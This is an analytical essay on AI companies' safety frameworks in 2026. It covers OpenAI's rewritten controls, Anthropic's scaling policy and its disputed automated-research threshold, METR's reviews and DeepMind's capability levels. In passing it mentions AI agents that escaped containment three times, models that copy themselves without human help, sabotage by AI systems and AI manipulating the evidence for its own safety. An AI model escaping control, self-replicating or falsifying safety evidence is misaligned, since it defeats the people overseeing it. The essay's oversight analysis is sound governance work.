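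OpenAI has been changing this system since the summer. It described the original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

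Since November, OpenAI has required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its most advanced training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These rules partly answer Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI safety cases start only when the model is finished. They also depend less on recognising a particular dangerous capability, because a model without internet access is less able to do almost any kind of harm.

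In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, with version 3.0, it stopped promising to keep that commitment regardless of what its competitors did. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own.

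Anthropic's stated reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while less careful ones continued, those companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it."

This is itself a "might" claim, and Anthropic requires much less evidence for it than for its opposite. Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so.

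Karnofsky's 2024 primer suggested a narrower escape clause, under which a company could stop following its commitments if a developer who wasn't following them was close to building a more capable model. The commitments would then hold until somebody had evidence about one such rival, whereas Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay only once somebody has evidence about all of its rivals. The worry about unilateral pauses is reasonable, but Karnofsky's clause would have dealt with it while keeping the commitments in force in unclear cases.

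Version 3.4 requires more disclosure. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and explains why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky, its board and an independent trust have to approve the report.

The policy also uses different evidential thresholds for different hazards. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a model has to be able to replace scarce experts. For sabotage by the AI system itself, the system only has to be one that could plausibly do it, given its abilities and access. Anthropic sensibly accepts a fairly simple safety argument while the risk is "merely plausible", and expects a more elaborate one as the risk gets harder to rule out. The threshold for automating AI research, the hardest one to apply, uses a measure of the pace of progress.

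Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold for its tests to warn when a model might reach one of these levels before the next round. When a model reaches a level for misuse, a governance body must approve a safety case before general release. The third version of the framework, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

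### What the frameworks leave out

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks that companies had published by March 2025, including OpenAI's original 2023 framework. They believe AI development is very likely to end in disaster, but most of their criticisms don't depend on that belief.

Their first complaint is that a list of foreseeable dangers is not an estimate of the total danger. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can't detect as well as those they can. In its policy, for example, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, but admitted that it had left out persuasion because it didn't understand that danger. The 2026 escapes make this complaint more convincing. Karnofsky's partial answer is that the same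 protections often work against many dangers. Strong security for model weights is useful even if nobody has foreseen the thief's plan. A framework can therefore cover some unlisted hazards by accident, but the company won't know how many.

The second complaint is that companies present their estimates as facts. Collman and colleagues insert the missing words into the companies' texts, so that Google DeepMind's rules apply to models that "{we assess to}" pose severe risks. The missing words point to a real gap. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a test that wrongly showed danger, but included no way to discover that a test had wrongly shown safety. The decisions about Opus 4 and Astra show that companies can act without being certain, but a company that wrongly believes it has ruled out a capability will see no need to. Publishing how often each test detects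 the capability in a model known to have it would help more than rewording the policy.

Collman and colleagues also object that no framework puts a number on the total risk or on how much risk the company will accept. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. They would like AI companies to also publish how reliable their safeguards are and what rates of false alarms and misses they will tolerate.

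Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this, although version 3.4 requires an overall assessment rather than a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about estimates of extinction risk apply here too, since a company could easily produce a precise figure that meant very little. Asking a company for an acceptable miss rate is more practical. The company can choose one without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and outsiders can then ask whether its tests are good enough to meet it.

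### Developers' reasons and the cost of false alarms

Developers have reasons for leaving their triggers flexible. Anthropic found that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Its first policy included a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. The company later decided that this ability, at the specified level, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. Karnofsky adds that researching every threshold thoroughly before publishing anything would have taken companies years, while models kept improving.

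False alarms are also expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on the computing it has to monitor, so the monitoring costs $2 billion. If monitoring halves the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, it pays for itself only when the chance without monitoring is above 4% a year. That threshold doesn't seem high for a model that may be able to break into hardened systems, at a company whose agents have recently escaped three times, but it would be high for a model that couldn't do the dangerous tasks in any warning test.

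A developer's precautions also burden other people. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra's cyber abilities would also block legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to fix their own security weaknesses. The limits could therefore leave some systems open to attack, as in the earlier example of the grid operators. Giving vetted defenders access reduces this problem, and Anthropic makes similar exceptions to its filters for trusted users.

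These costs justify changing a badly designed trigger, but they also give a company a motive to decide that a trigger is badly designed just as a valuable model approaches it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework the same month it warned about Astra, and Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February. Some of those changes made the rules stricter, and both companies published their reasons for major revisions. But at both companies, executives make the final decision on whether the evidence is good enough to proceed, and ordinarily no outsider has to agree.

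## Why was it hard to say whether Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold?

On November 10, 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research. A day earlier, it had published a report saying that its newest model had not. OpenAI had resolved its doubts about Astra within a month by testing the model. Anthropic's threshold is harder to check because it depends largely on how fast AI is improving, which nobody can determine by testing a single model.

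### Two ways to meet the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers automated AI research because it could make all the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly. A company can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- Replacement: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: it must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research.

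To count as acceleration, the new pace must also be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. And it must seem likely that progress will speed up further if the trend continues.

The conditions require different amounts of evidence. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of its pace, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of it. The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be in that expectation or how far in the future the doubling can be. Under a literal reading, a company that expected its pace to double in 2030 would meet the threshold today.

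### Why doubled productivity is not enough

The policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for overall progress to double. That is three years of efficiency gains at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3), so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Doubling the labour would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

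Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate that the labour has to increase four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Tenfold is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

Such reports are weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claimed fourfold gain from an earlier model. Taken literally, the claim means that AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. The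 post calls this very unlikely.

### The February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could automate all of it. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reached the same conclusion.

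METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence because many people were using the model and someone would probably have noticed. But it would provide no such evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

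Anthropic then changed the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated version among the policy changes since the previous report. The report covers the company's models as of July 15, including Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

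The company therefore had to rely more on estimates of its pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the public report's statement that leading indicators, which show a change before finished models do, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

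Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

On September 1, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. One reason was that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was "in line with current trends". By Anthropic's own private estimate, however, the trend was already close to the threshold, so being in line with it was not reassuring.

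### METR's figure of 1.97

On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. They calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

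"Less than a factor of 2" suggests a safety margin that the private figures did not show, although it is literally true of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, and it would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic does its research.

The researchers' views also show that a trigger's wording can determine whether the evidence meets it. If the policy had required action whenever Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling, as OpenAI did with Astra, the August evidence would have been enough. Under a rule that requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was.

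### How fast was Anthropic moving by October?

On the same day, METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

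The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
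| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

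These estimates are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A rough calculation, which assumes that the uncertainty around the 1.9 estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. With the same spread, the chance would be 46% for an estimate of 1.97 and 54% for an estimate of 2.03. A company that reports only whether its best estimate is above 2 would give opposite answers for those two estimates, although the evidence is almost the same.

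METR's measure also differs somewhat from what the policy describes. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace before AI helped much, which may have been faster than the average for METR's earlier period. The policy also refers to capabilities in general, whereas METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, the index could overstate how close AI is to taking over research.

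Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by the result. He points out that a single jump in ability, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. He thinks that explanation no longer holds once Anthropic's recent internal models are added, which raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Before METR published its study, outsiders would have had much less reason to think the threshold was close.

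### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on October 26 and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
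- On November 10, it said it had determined that it met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It was not relying on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but its observations dated from September 23, before it had finished its broader study.

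Both of Anthropic's statements can be true because the threshold covers both observed and expected progress. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and have recently been gaining 18, which is less than double. If the company forecasts that the next models will gain 25 points a year, it expects the rate to at least double, and the policy counts that as meeting the threshold, even if the newest model can't replace anyone.

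But someone who read only the system card could easily conclude that Anthropic was still below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his section on the card's finding "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". The card would have been clearer if it had reported the company's expected pace next to its finding about the model.

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as current, so the definition had not changed since the determination.

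### Late evidence and missing evidence

In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Researchers have to find an improvement, train a model with it and test that model before the improvement shows up in a score, and it takes several models to show a trend. METR's verdict on the July 15 models appeared 16 weeks after that date. In that time, a company moving at double speed would make as much progress as it previously made in about 32 weeks.

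This is a good reason to let expectations count, but outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. According to Zinner, METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. The prospectus doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. The public therefore can't judge the main evidence for the determination.

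Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself increase the danger. METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely and disclose when a finding depended on redacted information. But even publishing everything might not have resolved the disagreement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

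Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Letting officials read it in confidence would largely address Anthropic's concern about competitors, and at least someone outside the company could later compare its forecasts with what happened.

### Who decided, and what happened next

Under the policy, Anthropic itself determines whether it has met the threshold. An independent trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the company's directors. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders, including the election of the other directors. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary on the August report, the trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not. METR reviewed the section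 on automated research as part of its own study but had no power to decide whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold are as follows:

- to run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
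- to assess systematically whether its models behave as intended;
- to make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- to publish its progress in Risk Reports, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which it has not committed to follow on its own, are much more demanding. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them. The developer should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence for their own safety.

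GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that until February the policy required a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. This threshold is meant to define the "highly capable" models that Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has enough evidence about its competitors. That promise also applies to particular models, and Anthropic based its November determination on models it had not yet publicly identified.

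Anthropic justified the change by pointing to less careful rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee writing in a personal capacity adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical response, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its promises, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

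The critics are right that the trigger now has much weaker consequences. In September, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. When Anthropic met its threshold for that danger two months later, its policy called mainly for more security work, monitoring and reporting.

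The weak consequences probably also made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met before observing a doubling. If a false alarm had meant halting development for months, the company would have had a strong motive to wait for better evidence, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 could have been worth billions of dollars. If the response were stricter, someone other than the company would therefore need to judge the evidence.

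In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It had specified the threshold in advance but had not finished deciding what to do once it was met.
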